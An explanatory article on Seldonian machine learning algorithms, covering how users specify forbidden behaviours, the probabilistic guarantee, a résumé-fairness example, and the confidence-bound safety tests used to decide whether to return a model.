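# Letting non-experts specify behaviors that a learning algorithm must provably avoid

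## What problem does this approach try to solve?

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that lets its user name a behavior that must not occur. It keeps the probability of returning a model with that behavior at or below a limit the user sets. If the data do not support that guarantee, the algorithm returns no model and reports "No Solution Found". Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues presented the framework in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in November 2019.

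The framework addresses a gap between what people know and what learning software requires them to specify. A medical researcher who wants software to adjust an insulin pump can recognize dangerously low blood sugar in a patient's record. But UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview by the research group behind the framework, points out that the researcher cannot tell which pump settings would make it more frequent in a particular patient. Similarly, a hiring manager can easily say that a screening tool must not underrate women, but would struggle to say which numbers inside the tool would make it do so.

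A learning algorithm has a designer, usually a machine learning researcher, who builds it, and a user, who applies it to a real problem. The user may be almost anyone. Thomas and colleagues mention a child with a Lego robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel and a scientist analyzing measurements.

### Models, data and averages

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as a résumé rating into a predicted aptitude or a blood sugar reading into a dose. It contains adjustable numbers. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, while a large neural network has billions. A learning algorithm uses training data, which are records of past cases, to pick one of the models it could return. It picks by an objective, a score that it tries to make as good as possible. For numerical predictions, the objective is usually a low mean squared error, which is the average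 squared difference between the predicted and true values.

The average that matters is the population average, taken over everyone the model will be applied to. Nobody has data on all those people, so the algorithm can only compute a sample average over the cases in its data, which differs from the population average by chance. For example, a treatment that harmed 10 percent of the patients in a study may harm 8 or 14 percent of patients in general.

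An upper confidence bound is a way of allowing for bad luck. It is a number computed from the sample that exceeds the population average with a stated probability. One standard recipe, Hoeffding's inequality, adds to the sample average a margin of

b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where m is the number of cases, b is the width of the range in which each measurement can fall, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound comes out too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen patients suffered harm. Each patient counts as 0 or 1, so b is 1, and with δ at 5 percent the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The bound is then 13.9 percent. Had the study covered only 100 patients, 10 of them harmed, the margin would be 12.2 points and the bound 22.2 percent. The sample average is the same in both cases, but the smaller study supports a much weaker claim.

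### An unfair result from fair data

Thomas and colleagues constructed an example in which unwanted behavior arises without bad data or careless use. An employer wants to predict the aptitude of job applicants from a single number that rates their résumés. Applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B. Aptitudes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 1 for group A and −1 for group B. A résumé rating equals the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise, which has the same distribution in both groups. The employer has accurate records of 1,000 past applicants and fits a straight line to them by minimizing squared error. The records include group membership, but the line does not use it as an input.

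The example uses one of many possible definitions of unfairness. Predictions are unfair if they run too high on average for one group and too low for the other. A lower average prediction for group B is not unfair in itself, because aptitudes in this invented population really are lower on average in B. The measure of unfairness is the average prediction error (prediction minus truth) in group A minus the average error in group B. A value of zero means that the line's average error is the same for both groups.

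Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each, fitted a line to each set, and computed each line's true gap. The mean gap was −0.67, so on average the lines underrated group A relative to group B by about two thirds of a point, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

The data are not at fault, though a user who noticed the gap would probably suspect them: neither group is a minority, the records contain no bias, and new applicants come from the same population as the old ones. More data would not help, because with unlimited records the fitted line settles at two thirds of the résumé rating and its gap is still −0.67. Hiding group membership from the algorithm would not help either, because the line never used it.

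Thomas and colleagues also argue that the straight line doesn't cause the gap, because no curve could achieve a lower squared error. A slightly bent curve does achieve a lower error, because the applicants are a mixture of two bell curves (the best predictor for a rating x is x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2)). But this curve still has a gap of about −0.65, so their conclusion stands.

The gap arises because the line is chosen to minimize expected squared error. A résumé rating mixes aptitude with luck, and an applicant with a very high rating has probably had some of both. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is therefore closer to the overall average than the rating is. Here the line moves every rating a third of the way towards zero. The average member of group A has an aptitude and a rating of 1 but receives a prediction of 0.67, and the average member of group B has an aptitude and a rating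 of −1 but receives −0.67. On average, the predictions are a third of a point too low for group A and a third too high for group B, which accounts for the whole gap.

Only lines with a slope of 1 have no gap, and the most accurate of these predicts a value equal to the rating. Its mean squared error is 1, compared with 0.67 for the least-squares line. So an algorithm that optimizes only for accuracy will reliably pick an unfair line in this population, and will do so more reliably with more data.

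Given enough data, fitting a separate line for each group would close the gap, because a least-squares line has an average error of zero on the group that supplied its data. But the employer would then have to know each new applicant's group, which résumés generally omit. A gap can also remain when data is scarce. In a different simulated population, separate lines fitted to five people from each group left an average gap of 0.42. Separate lines also fail if the user considers an overestimate worse than an underestimate of the same size, because errors that cancel in a plain average no longer cancel when weighted differently.

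### Why the usual remedies ask too much of the user

Machine learning had ways of restraining an algorithm long before 2019. Thomas and colleagues argue that each one requires knowledge the typical user lacks, though they do not deny that these methods work for people who have that knowledge.

The most direct remedy is a hard limit, which removes unacceptable models before the search begins. In the résumé problem, someone who knew the population could keep the gap within 0.1 in either direction by allowing only slopes between 0.95 and 1.05. But the employer does not know the population and has only 1,000 records, and working out from them which lines are acceptable is the original problem. Setting a limit is far harder for a neural network that controls a robot, since no one can list the settings under which the robot would never injure a person. Hard limits work well where engineers understand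 a system in detail, and control theory has many examples.

More elaborate versions of this idea have the same problem. Chance-constrained optimization allows a small probability of harm, but in its usual form the user must supply the probability distribution of the conditions in which the model will be used. Robust optimization looks for a model that performs tolerably across a range of possible environments, but most such methods perform poorly unless the user can specify a small range that contains the real environment.

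A penalty asks for less. The algorithm adds the unwanted quantity to its objective, multiplied by a weight λ, and then minimizes the total:

mean squared error + λ × size of the gap.

If λ is too small, the algorithm does little to reduce the gap, and if it is too large, the predictions lose accuracy unnecessarily. In the simulations by Thomas and colleagues, the smallest λ that brought the average gap below 0.1 was about 4.9. A user could not tell this from the problem statement. They found it by running the experiment many times with far more data than an employer would have. In an earlier account of the same example, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) considered a user whose choice of λ is off by a factor of two. At 2.45 the average gap is well above 0.1, and at 9.8 the gap is small enough but the predictions are needlessly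 inaccurate.

Even after computing the Pareto frontier (the set of best available compromises between accuracy and fairness), the user still has to pick a point on it, which amounts to picking λ.

The same difficulty occurs in much larger models. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, describe a neural network in which at least half of the adjustable numbers had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs. They also construct a small problem for which no weight works. Every value below 1 breaks the limit, and every value above 1 goes further than the limit requires and greatly reduces performance.

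Their preferred alternative is to state the limit itself and let the algorithm adjust the weight during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model is well within the limit. This resolves much of the complaint about λ, because the user no longer has to guess it. But as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a model that meets a constraint on the training data need not meet it on new data. A small sample can be unrepresentative, and an algorithm that searches for a line with no gap in the sample may well find one with a large gap in the population. This argument has held up better than the other one Thomas and colleagues make against penalties, and it is why their algorithms compute confidence bounds instead of relying on sample averages.

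### What the user states and what the designer must deliver

A Seldonian algorithm takes a threshold ε instead of λ. The threshold is the amount of the unwanted quantity that the user will tolerate. For the résumé problem, ε might be 0.1, meaning that the average errors for the two groups may differ by at most a tenth of a point of aptitude. The employer can judge whether that is acceptable without analyzing any data, because ε is in the same units as the predictions. The meaning of λ depends on the size of the squared error, which the employer does not know in advance. Thomas and colleagues therefore conclude that ε is easier to choose. Their argument is good where the units are familiar, as with grades or blood sugar, but weaker when the statistic itself is hard to interpret.

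Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) later described this mismatch in programming terms in *Conformal Policy Control*. The user has a declarative goal, meaning an outcome such as keeping risk below some level, but most algorithms accept only imperative instructions, such as the value of a penalty weight. Without a principled way to translate the goal into instructions, users must learn by trial and error which instruction produces which outcome, and in a risky setting the errors may hurt someone.

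The Seldonian framework makes that translation the designer's responsibility. The user supplies a definition of the forbidden behavior, the threshold, and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that violates the definition. The designer must build an algorithm that respects δ without knowing in advance which definition a user will choose or what the data will look like. This makes the designer's work harder. It also requires more computation from the user, and more data before the algorithm will return anything. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the added difficulty for the designer but think the tradeoff is worthwhile, because a designer does the difficult part once and many users without statistical training can then rely on that work.

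### Origins and name

This line of work began with the narrower problem of improving a decision-making system without risking a change for the worse. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) introduced an algorithm that let users forbid only poor performance, by setting a performance floor and a tolerance δ. The algorithm either returned a new decision rule or reported No Solution Found, and the probability that it returned a rule that performed below the floor was at most δ. They tested it on two standard test problems and on a digital marketing task with data from a large company.

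The 2017 preprint removed that restriction by letting users supply their own definitions of undesirable behavior. It also introduced the name "Seldonian" and algorithms for numerical prediction and insulin dosing. The *Science* report added an algorithm for yes-or-no predictions and tested it on five definitions of fairness.

The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. In UMass Amherst's announcement, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that the laws fail partly because they require certainty, and a robot that must be sure of harming no one cannot act at all. Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which share a universe with the robot stories, reasons about safety in terms of probability. The algorithms do the same, so they guarantee only that a bad model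 is unlikely.

UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package for applying and testing such algorithms, lists further research on populations that change over time, deliberately corrupted training data, and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the approach to language models.

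The framework addresses cases in which someone knows what must not happen but has had no workable way to specify this to the algorithm. It does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and it does not protect against harms that the user never thought to mention. Thomas and colleagues describe their algorithms as proofs of principle and do not recommend using the trained models directly in clinics or admissions offices.

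## What exactly does the guarantee promise?

A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy this condition for each constraint that its user imposes:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the entire set of training records. The algorithm a is a function that turns a data set into a model, so a(D) is the model it returns after training on D. The constraint function g gives every possible model a number, which is positive if the model shows the forbidden behavior and zero or negative if it does not. Pr means probability, and δ is the highest probability of a violation that the user will tolerate. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm's output must comply with a probability of at least 95 percent.

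In the résumé example, an employer who tolerates a gap of 0.1 between the two groups' average errors would use

g(line) = |gap| − 0.1.

The least-squares line has a gap of −0.67, so its g is 0.57 and it violates the constraint. The line that predicts a value equal to the rating has no gap, so its g is −0.1 and it complies. Both values of g are for the whole population of applicants, not just the employer's 1,000 records.

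The employer only has to write down the formula for g. Nobody needs to know its value for any particular line, since that would require knowing the population.

### Only the data are random

Whether a given line violates the constraint is a fixed fact about that line and the population. Chance comes in because the employer's 1,000 past applicants are one draw out of many possible ones, and a different draw would have led the algorithm to a different line. (UMass Amherst adds that any random numbers the algorithm uses count as part of D.)

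Thomas and colleagues explain δ through repetition. If someone drew a very large number of complete training sets from the same population and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5 percent of the outputs would violate the constraint when δ is 0.05. The employer has one data set and runs the algorithm once. δ describes how reliable the procedure is, much as a factory's defect rate describes a production line rather than any single item.

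### Refusal counts as compliance

With three past applicants on record, no algorithm could say much about the gap of any line. If it had to return a line anyway, it could not keep the promise. Thomas and colleagues solve this by adding No Solution Found to the list of possible outputs and defining its g as zero or less, so that a refusal never counts as a violation. (Their 2017 preprint prints the opposite sign, which would make every refusal a violation and defeat the purpose.)

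An algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the condition perfectly. Thomas and colleagues address this by making the designer's goal to find the most useful algorithm among those that satisfy the user's constraints. An algorithm that never returns a model should score badly on usefulness. But finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so they require only that the constraints hold and that the algorithm tries to produce a good model. The guarantee therefore does not promise that a model will be accurate, or that the user will ever receive one.

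The assumption that refusal is harmless is reasonable when the user already has something acceptable in place, such as a doctor's current insulin settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* leaves the decision about what to do after a refusal to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable when someone must make a new decision and has nothing to fall back on.

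### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

Once a model is fixed, nothing random remains, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1. For example, a line through zero with a slope of 0.8 has a gap of −0.4 in the résumé population, and no data set can change that. Requiring the returned model to be safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, such as 95 percent, would therefore amount to requiring that it be safe, which is the hard limit that the employer had no means of checking.

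Another option is to require strong evidence about each model. The algorithm would compute an upper confidence bound on g for every model it could return, admit those whose bound is zero or less, and return the most accurate of them. The chance of wrongly admitting any one violating model is at most δ. But every violating model adds another chance of error, and Thomas and colleagues point out that the chance of returning one can be as high as δ times the number of models, up to 1.

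Suppose there are 20 models that all violate the constraint, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If these chances are independent, at least one model passes in 64 percent of data sets, and the algorithm returns one that passed. If no two models ever pass on the same data set, one of them passes every time. An algorithm that chooses among straight lines has infinitely many candidates. Prinster and colleagues describe the same problem in choosing among decision rules, where picking the most ambitious rule that still looks safe favors rules that happen to look less risky in the data than they are.

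The Seldonian condition applies to a(D), the model that the whole procedure returns, so it must hold despite any bias from searching through many models. The designer has to allow for this bias, usually by holding back some data to test only the chosen model.

### The limit inside g and the tolerance δ

Constraints often contain a probability of their own, which is easy to confuse with δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant. A user who wants it to miss at most 0.1 percent of cancers would put that limit inside g:

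g(network) = (probability of calling a malignant tumor benign) − 0.001.

The 0.1 percent is the largest share of patients that any one network may miss. The tolerance δ limits the chance that the training data lead the algorithm to return a network that misses more than that.

Suppose 100 hospitals collect separate data from the same population and run the algorithm with δ at 0.05. On average, at most five will receive a network that misses more than one cancer in 1,000. The others will receive either a network that stays within that limit or no network at all. Reducing δ to 0.01 lowers the expected number of hospitals with a network over the limit to at most one, but it doesn't lower the limit itself, which the user chose.

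The condition also sets no limit on how bad a violating network can be. If such networks missed every cancer, a patient with cancer at a randomly chosen hospital could have about a 5.1 percent chance of being missed (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001). This case is extreme because a network that poor would almost never pass a competent test. But someone who wants to guarantee an overall miss rate of 0.1 percent cannot do so with this condition when δ is 0.05.

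A limit on an average also doesn't protect each person. The fairest line in the résumé example has no gap between the groups, but its predictions are off by more than a point for about a third of applicants because the ratings are so noisy. A user who wants to limit large individual errors has to include that in the constraint, for example by capping the share of applicants whose error exceeds one point.

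### Several constraints at once

A user may impose several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The framework requires each one to hold separately with probability at least 1 − δ. Two constraints with δ at 0.05 could fail on different data sets, so the definition guarantees only a 90 percent chance that both hold. With 20 such constraints, it doesn't guarantee any chance that all of them hold together.

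A user who needs two constraints to hold jointly can combine them. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues suggested a single function that equals 0 if a model meets both constraints and 1 otherwise, so that one tolerance covers both.

In practice, the chance of violating at least one constraint is often smaller than the definition allows. Many Seldonian algorithms test a single candidate on held-out data and return it only if it passes the test for every constraint. A candidate that violates a constraint passes that constraint's test with probability at most δ, the tolerance set for that constraint. So if every δ is 0.05, the chance of returning a model that violates at least one constraint is at most 0.05, however many constraints there are.

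### What the recipient of a model can conclude

The condition limits the probability that the algorithm returns a bad model, but not the probability that a model is bad given that the algorithm returned it, which can be much higher.

Suppose 1,000 employers, each with a separate set of records, run a Seldonian algorithm with δ at 0.05. Each wants groups A and B to differ by no more than 0.1 in their average predictions and by no more than 0.1 in their average errors. Thomas and colleagues use this combination as an example of impossible demands. Group A's true average aptitude is two points higher than group B's, so no line can satisfy both demands, because equal average errors would put the average predictions about two points apart.

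On average, at most 50 of the 1,000 employers receive a model, and the rest are told No Solution Found. All of these models violate the constraint, because no model can satisfy it. The guarantee still holds, because on average no more than 5 percent of runs return a violating model. An employer who receives a model would therefore be wrong to conclude that it is 95 percent likely to comply.

The number would probably be much lower with this constraint and a reasonable amount of data, because the best available lines miss the target by a wide margin. Failure rates near δ are more likely when the best candidates only just violate the limit, but the employer doesn't know which situation applies.

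The share of returned models that violate the constraint can be as high as δ divided by the solution rate, which is how often the algorithm returns a model. With δ at 0.05, that is about 5.6 percent if the algorithm returns a model nine times in ten, 10 percent if it does so half the time, and 50 percent if it does so one time in ten. A returned model therefore deserves more trust if the algorithm usually returns one on similar problems than if it almost never does. Calculating the actual probability that a returned model violates the constraint would require assuming how often candidate models violate it, just as the meaning of a positive medical test depends on how common the disease is. Thomas and colleagues mention a possible extension of the framework, a Bayesian version that would include such assumptions.

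Specialists make this mistake too. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to models that convert records about people into numbers for other models to use. Its formal definition is the standard one, which counts No Solution Found as fair. But the paper then explains this definition as meaning that any model the algorithm learns has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being fair, which does not follow. The UMass Amherst tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* is more careful and calls the phrase "safe to return" colloquial.

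The tolerance δ also applies only to a single run. A user who gets a refusal may well collect more data and try again. Thomas and colleagues note that the chance of ever receiving a violating model can reach k times δ over k runs, so with δ set to 0.05, the guarantee no longer limits that chance after 20 runs. They suggest that methods designed for repeated testing could keep the total chance at δ, but leave this to future work.

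### How it compares with related guarantees

Learning theory has long used guarantees that set both an error level and a probability. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the training data ("probably"), it returns a model whose error is at most ε ("approximately"). Thomas and colleagues call their guarantee similar in spirit, and setting g to the error minus ε gives the same formula. But PAC theory is mostly about prediction error, and it is used to work out how much data an algorithm needs to succeed. A Seldonian algorithm lets the user choose which quantity to bound, and it must meet the guarantee with whatever data it has, returning no solution if necessary.

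Chance-constrained optimization, which dates from the 1950s, uses a formula that looks almost identical:

Pr( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here θ is one fixed model and W is the random situation in which it will operate, such as the surroundings a robot encounters tomorrow. The δ in this formula is therefore a rate of harm for one model, like the 0.1 percent in the tumor example, and is different from the Seldonian δ. The usual version assumes that the distribution of W is known, so that distribution determines which models are acceptable, and no training data are involved.

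Some variants do work from samples, and for these the contrast is weaker. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses one of these, the scenario approach, to certify systems that evolve partly at random. Its guarantee also has two levels. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ over the sample, the chance of a violation is at most α₁. Thomas and colleagues knew of sample-based methods in 2019, but objected that most of them restrict the objective, the set of models or the type of distribution, and they knew of none that could handle the résumé problem. The form of their guarantee was already familiar, but their framework adds the range of constraints and learning problems it covers and the division of labor between user and designer.

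Prinster and colleagues' method instead keeps the expected harm at or below a limit, where the average runs over draws of the data as well as over individual cases. If the limit is 10 percent, an expected-value guarantee allows an algorithm whose models harm 20 percent of people on half of all data sets and nobody on the other half. A Seldonian guarantee with δ at 0.05 forbids that algorithm, but it allows one whose models harm everyone on 5 percent of data sets and 10 percent of people on the rest. The expected-value guarantee forbids this second algorithm because its average harm is 14.5 percent.

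Neither promise is stronger in every case, as Prinster and colleagues acknowledge. An expected-value limit makes more sense for someone who will train many models and cares about total harm, while a high-probability limit suits someone who will train one model and has to use it. The method from Prinster and colleagues also has a practical advantage. It can constrain a model trained by somebody else, by blending that model's behavior with that of a known safe one, whereas a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee covers only the models it produces itself.

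### In what sense "provably"

A designer proves that, for any population, the algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a violating model. The proof assumes that the training records are independent draws from the population and that the model is then used on that same population, so it no longer applies if the population changes after training. It also doesn't establish that any particular model complies.

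*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) ranks statistical guarantees of this kind below deterministic ones, which rule out failure altogether. But it considers deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain, so "provably" is a fair word for an algorithm whose confidence bound is valid for every population. Hoeffding's inequality provides such a bound when each measurement has a known range, and exact bounds exist for yes-or-no outcomes. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses an exact bound to keep a violation rate within its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, at any sample size.

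The guarantee is weaker when the bound is only approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such bounds quasi-Seldonian. They object to relabeling one as Seldonian by assuming that averages follow a bell curve, because on real problems averages do so only roughly. By that standard, the language-model method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* is quasi-Seldonian in its main version, despite the claim of a proof in its abstract, because it relies on a test that is exact only for bell-curved averages. The guarantee from Luo and colleagues also depends on the fairness test including the most unfair use of their model's output, since otherwise it doesn't cover every possible use. In practice they train a model to approximate that worst case, and if the training misses a more unfair use, the bound can be too low.

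## How does the algorithm decide whether to return a model?

Most Seldonian algorithms split the data in two. They use one part to choose a single candidate model and the other to test it. The test computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports No Solution Found. UMass Amherst warns against calling this design "the" Seldonian algorithm, since any procedure that respects δ qualifies. The 2025 method for language models has the same structure.

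### The safety test in the résumé problem

Thomas and colleagues wrote an algorithm called non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR) for problems like the employer's. It uses 20 percent of the records for candidate selection and the other 80 percent for the safety test. An employer with 1,000 past applicants would choose a line using 200 of them and test it on the other 800.

The test has to bound the gap, which is a difference between two averages, whereas the usual bounds apply to a single average. NDLR gets around this by pairing each held-out applicant from group A with one from group B and computing, for each pair,

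Z = (prediction error for the A applicant) − (prediction error for the B applicant).

The average of Z over the whole population equals the gap. With groups of equal size, 800 applicants make 400 pairs. If one group is larger, its extra members go unused.

The constraint limits the gap in both directions, so NDLR computes one upper bound on the average of Z and another on the average of −Z. It returns the line only if both bounds are at most ε. NDLR allows each bound a failure probability of δ/2, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

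This halving is stricter than the guarantee requires. With ε at 0.1, a violating line has a gap either above 0.1 or below −0.1, not both, so it can pass only if the bound on that side fails. Giving each bound the full δ would still keep the chance of returning a violating line at or below δ and would make NDLR's margin about 10 percent smaller.

### Why a violating model rarely passes

The proof is short. Let U be the upper confidence bound that the test computes for the candidate's g. The algorithm returns a violating model only if the candidate's g is above zero and U is at or below zero. In that case U is lower than the value it was supposed to exceed. Therefore

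Pr(algorithm returns a violating model) ≤ Pr(U < g(candidate)) ≤ δ.

The confidence bound's guarantee holds for a model fixed before anyone looks at the test data. The candidate meets this condition, even though it is computed from random data, because it depends only on the first part of the data, which is independent of the held-out second part. Given any particular first part, the candidate is fixed and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Since this is true for every possible first part, the overall probability of failure is also at most δ.

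The argument fails without that independence. A neural network large enough to memorize the aptitudes of 1,000 applicants makes no errors on them. If the algorithm tested the network on those same applicants, every Z would be zero and the network would appear perfectly fair, even if its gap among new applicants were large.

A user can accidentally lose independence by adjusting something after a refusal and testing again on the same held-out records, because those records are then being used for selection. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* therefore requires entirely new data for the safety test after a refusal. The example code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses the first 40 percent of the records for candidate selection and the rest for testing, without shuffling them. This is harmless if the records are in random order, but if they are sorted by date or group, the held-out part no longer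 represents the population.

The safety guarantee depends only on the bound and the data used to compute it, not on how the algorithm found the candidate. It holds even if the search is crude or stops too early, and whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. A poor search leads to more refusals or less accurate models, but the probability that a violating model passes is still at most δ.

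### Hoeffding's bound and the t-test bound

NDLR uses Hoeffding's inequality, so it adds a margin of b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ) to the sample average. The inequality guarantees that the average of m independent measurements falls short of the true average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²/b²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

The margin is wide because the inequality holds for every distribution within the range b. Thomas and colleagues assume that ratings and aptitudes have been scaled to lie between −3 and 3. If a line predicts a value equal to the rating, one applicant's error can range from −6 to 6, and the difference between two errors from −12 to 12, so b is 24. With 400 pairs and δ/2 at 0.025, the margin is 1.63, much larger than the bound of 0.1 the employer wanted.

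The correct b is the range of Z, which is twice the range of a single error. The published pseudocode describes b as a limit on the prediction errors, and anyone who followed that wording would use too small a value and lose the guarantee.

The alternative is a bound based on Student's t-test:

sample average + t × s / √m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the measurements in the sample, and t depends on δ and m and comes from a standard table. For a large sample, t is about 1.65 when δ is 0.05 and 1.96 when δ is 0.025. Quasi-non-discriminatory linear regression (QNDLR) is NDLR with this bound in place of Hoeffding's. For the same line and 400 pairs, s is about 1.4 and the margin is 0.14, less than a tenth of Hoeffding's.

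The two margins differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the worst distribution in the range, with half the pairs at −12 and half at 12, while the t-test bound uses the spread in the data. Both margins still exceed 0.1, so the algorithm refuses to return a line for an employer with 1,000 records, whichever bound it uses. Thomas and colleagues simulated this problem with 200 trials at each sample size. QNDLR began to return a line more often than not at around 10,000 records, and NDLR at around 300,000. NDLR never returned a line with a gap above 0.1, and QNDLR did so less often than the permitted 5 percent.

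Unless the measurements themselves follow a bell curve, the t-test bound relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. UMass Amherst's tutorial calls this reasonable if the sample is "sufficiently large", and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses almost the same words. The sample size needed depends on the data and can be very large for rare harms.

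### How the t-test fails on rare harms

Suppose a user forbids any model that harms more than 2 percent of people, with δ set to 0.05. The candidate model harms 3 percent, so it violates the constraint. The safety test has records on 50 people and scores each person 1 if the model would harm them and 0 if not.

The chance that none of the 50 is harmed is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 percent. In that case every score is 0, so the sample average and standard deviation are both 0. The margin is a multiple of the standard deviation, so it is also 0. The upper bound on the rate of harm is then 0, and the algorithm returns the model. If even one person in the sample were harmed, the bound would be 5.4 percent and the algorithm would not return the model. The violating model therefore passes 22 percent of the time, although the user asked for no more than 5 percent.

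Models that exceed the limit pass more often when they are close to it. A model that harms barely more than 2 percent of people passes about 36 percent of the time. With 150 test cases it still passes about 20 percent of the time, because a sample with one harm now passes too. With 1,000 cases it passes 6.4 percent of the time, which is close to what the user asked for.

A sample with no harm in it gives no information about how much harm varies, but the t-test bound is computed as if harm did not vary at all. The same error can occur with graded measurements. If a dosing rule usually causes mild changes in blood sugar but very occasionally causes a severe crash, a small sample without a crash will make both the average harm and its spread look too small.

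Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by pointing out that scientists use them widely, including in high-risk medical research. They also ask designers to state the false assumptions openly and ensure that the guarantee holds approximately on most problems. QNDLR meets that standard on the résumé problem, but an algorithm with the same bound does not meet it when the harm is rare and there are only a few dozen test cases.

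### Exact binomial bounds and newer alternatives

The approximation is unnecessary when each test case is either harmed or not harmed, because the number of harms in m independent cases follows a binomial distribution, whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly. The exact upper bound is the highest rate of harm at which the probability of seeing the observed number of harms or fewer is at least δ. With no harms in 50 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is the rate p for which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, or 5.8 percent. An algorithm with a limit of 2 percent would therefore refuse to return the model.

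Thomas and colleagues suggest replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound, which works for any measurements with a known range. Its margin has one part proportional to s/√m, like the t-test's, and another proportional to b/m. The second part guards against rare values missing from the sample, and it shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

The table gives the upper bound on the rate of harm for three samples, with δ at 0.05.

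| Harms observed | t-test | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 11.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% | 13.9% |

For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact bound is the best choice because it is valid at every sample size. The t-test bound gives up that guarantee and, with 1,000 cases, is hardly any narrower. If 10 of 1,000 cases were harmful and the limit were 2 percent, an algorithm using the exact bound would return the model, while one using Hoeffding's bound would refuse.

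The exact binomial bound does not apply to quantities with more than two values, such as prediction errors or blood sugar. For these, the empirical Bernstein bound can help a lot, but only with plenty of data. In the résumé problem with 400 pairs, its margin is 0.82, which is half of Hoeffding's 1.63 but still too large to be useful. With 40,000 pairs, its margin is 0.027 and Hoeffding's is 0.163, so only the empirical Bernstein bound could certify a gap below 0.1.

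Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, mention two further options. The first, Anderson's inequality, draws a band around the sample's distribution, wide enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, and takes the worst average that fits inside the band. The second is a much tighter interval that several researchers had proposed independently, but whose validity was still a conjecture in 2022. UMass Amherst expects that a proof could drastically reduce the amount of data these algorithms need. Until somebody proves it, an algorithm that relies on the interval is quasi-Seldonian, however well it performs in simulations.

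### Choosing a candidate that will pass

A safety test alone would make an algorithm safe but not very useful. If candidate selection only minimized squared error in the résumé problem, it would produce a line with a gap of about −0.67, and the test would reject it nearly every time.

Requiring a gap of at most 0.1 in the candidate data is not enough either. Accuracy improves as the gap widens, so the search would choose a line with a gap of almost exactly 0.1. The test adds its margin to the gap it measures, so the total would usually exceed 0.1.

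Candidate selection therefore predicts the outcome of the test. For each line it considers, it estimates the bound that the test would produce, using the average and standard deviation from the candidate data but the sample size of the held-out data. It then looks for the most accurate line whose predicted bound is at most ε. In NDLR, a line predicted to pass is scored by its mean squared error. A line predicted to fail gets a penalty larger than any possible squared error, plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds ε, which steers the search towards lines that can pass. If no line seems likely to pass, NDLR still tests the one that comes closest.

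The prediction tends to be too optimistic, because a search through many models favors those that happen to look good in the candidate data. QNDLR compensates by doubling the margin in the prediction, while the test itself uses the ordinary margin.

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants. The held-out part of the data contains 4,000 pairs and the t-test margin is 0.044, so a line passes if its gap there is at most 0.056. If the search's target gap in the candidate data were also exactly 0.056, the line would fail about half the time because of chance differences between the two parts of the data. Doubling the margin lowers the target to 0.012, and the line passes about 72 percent of the time, but its mean squared error rises from about 0.95 to 0.99.

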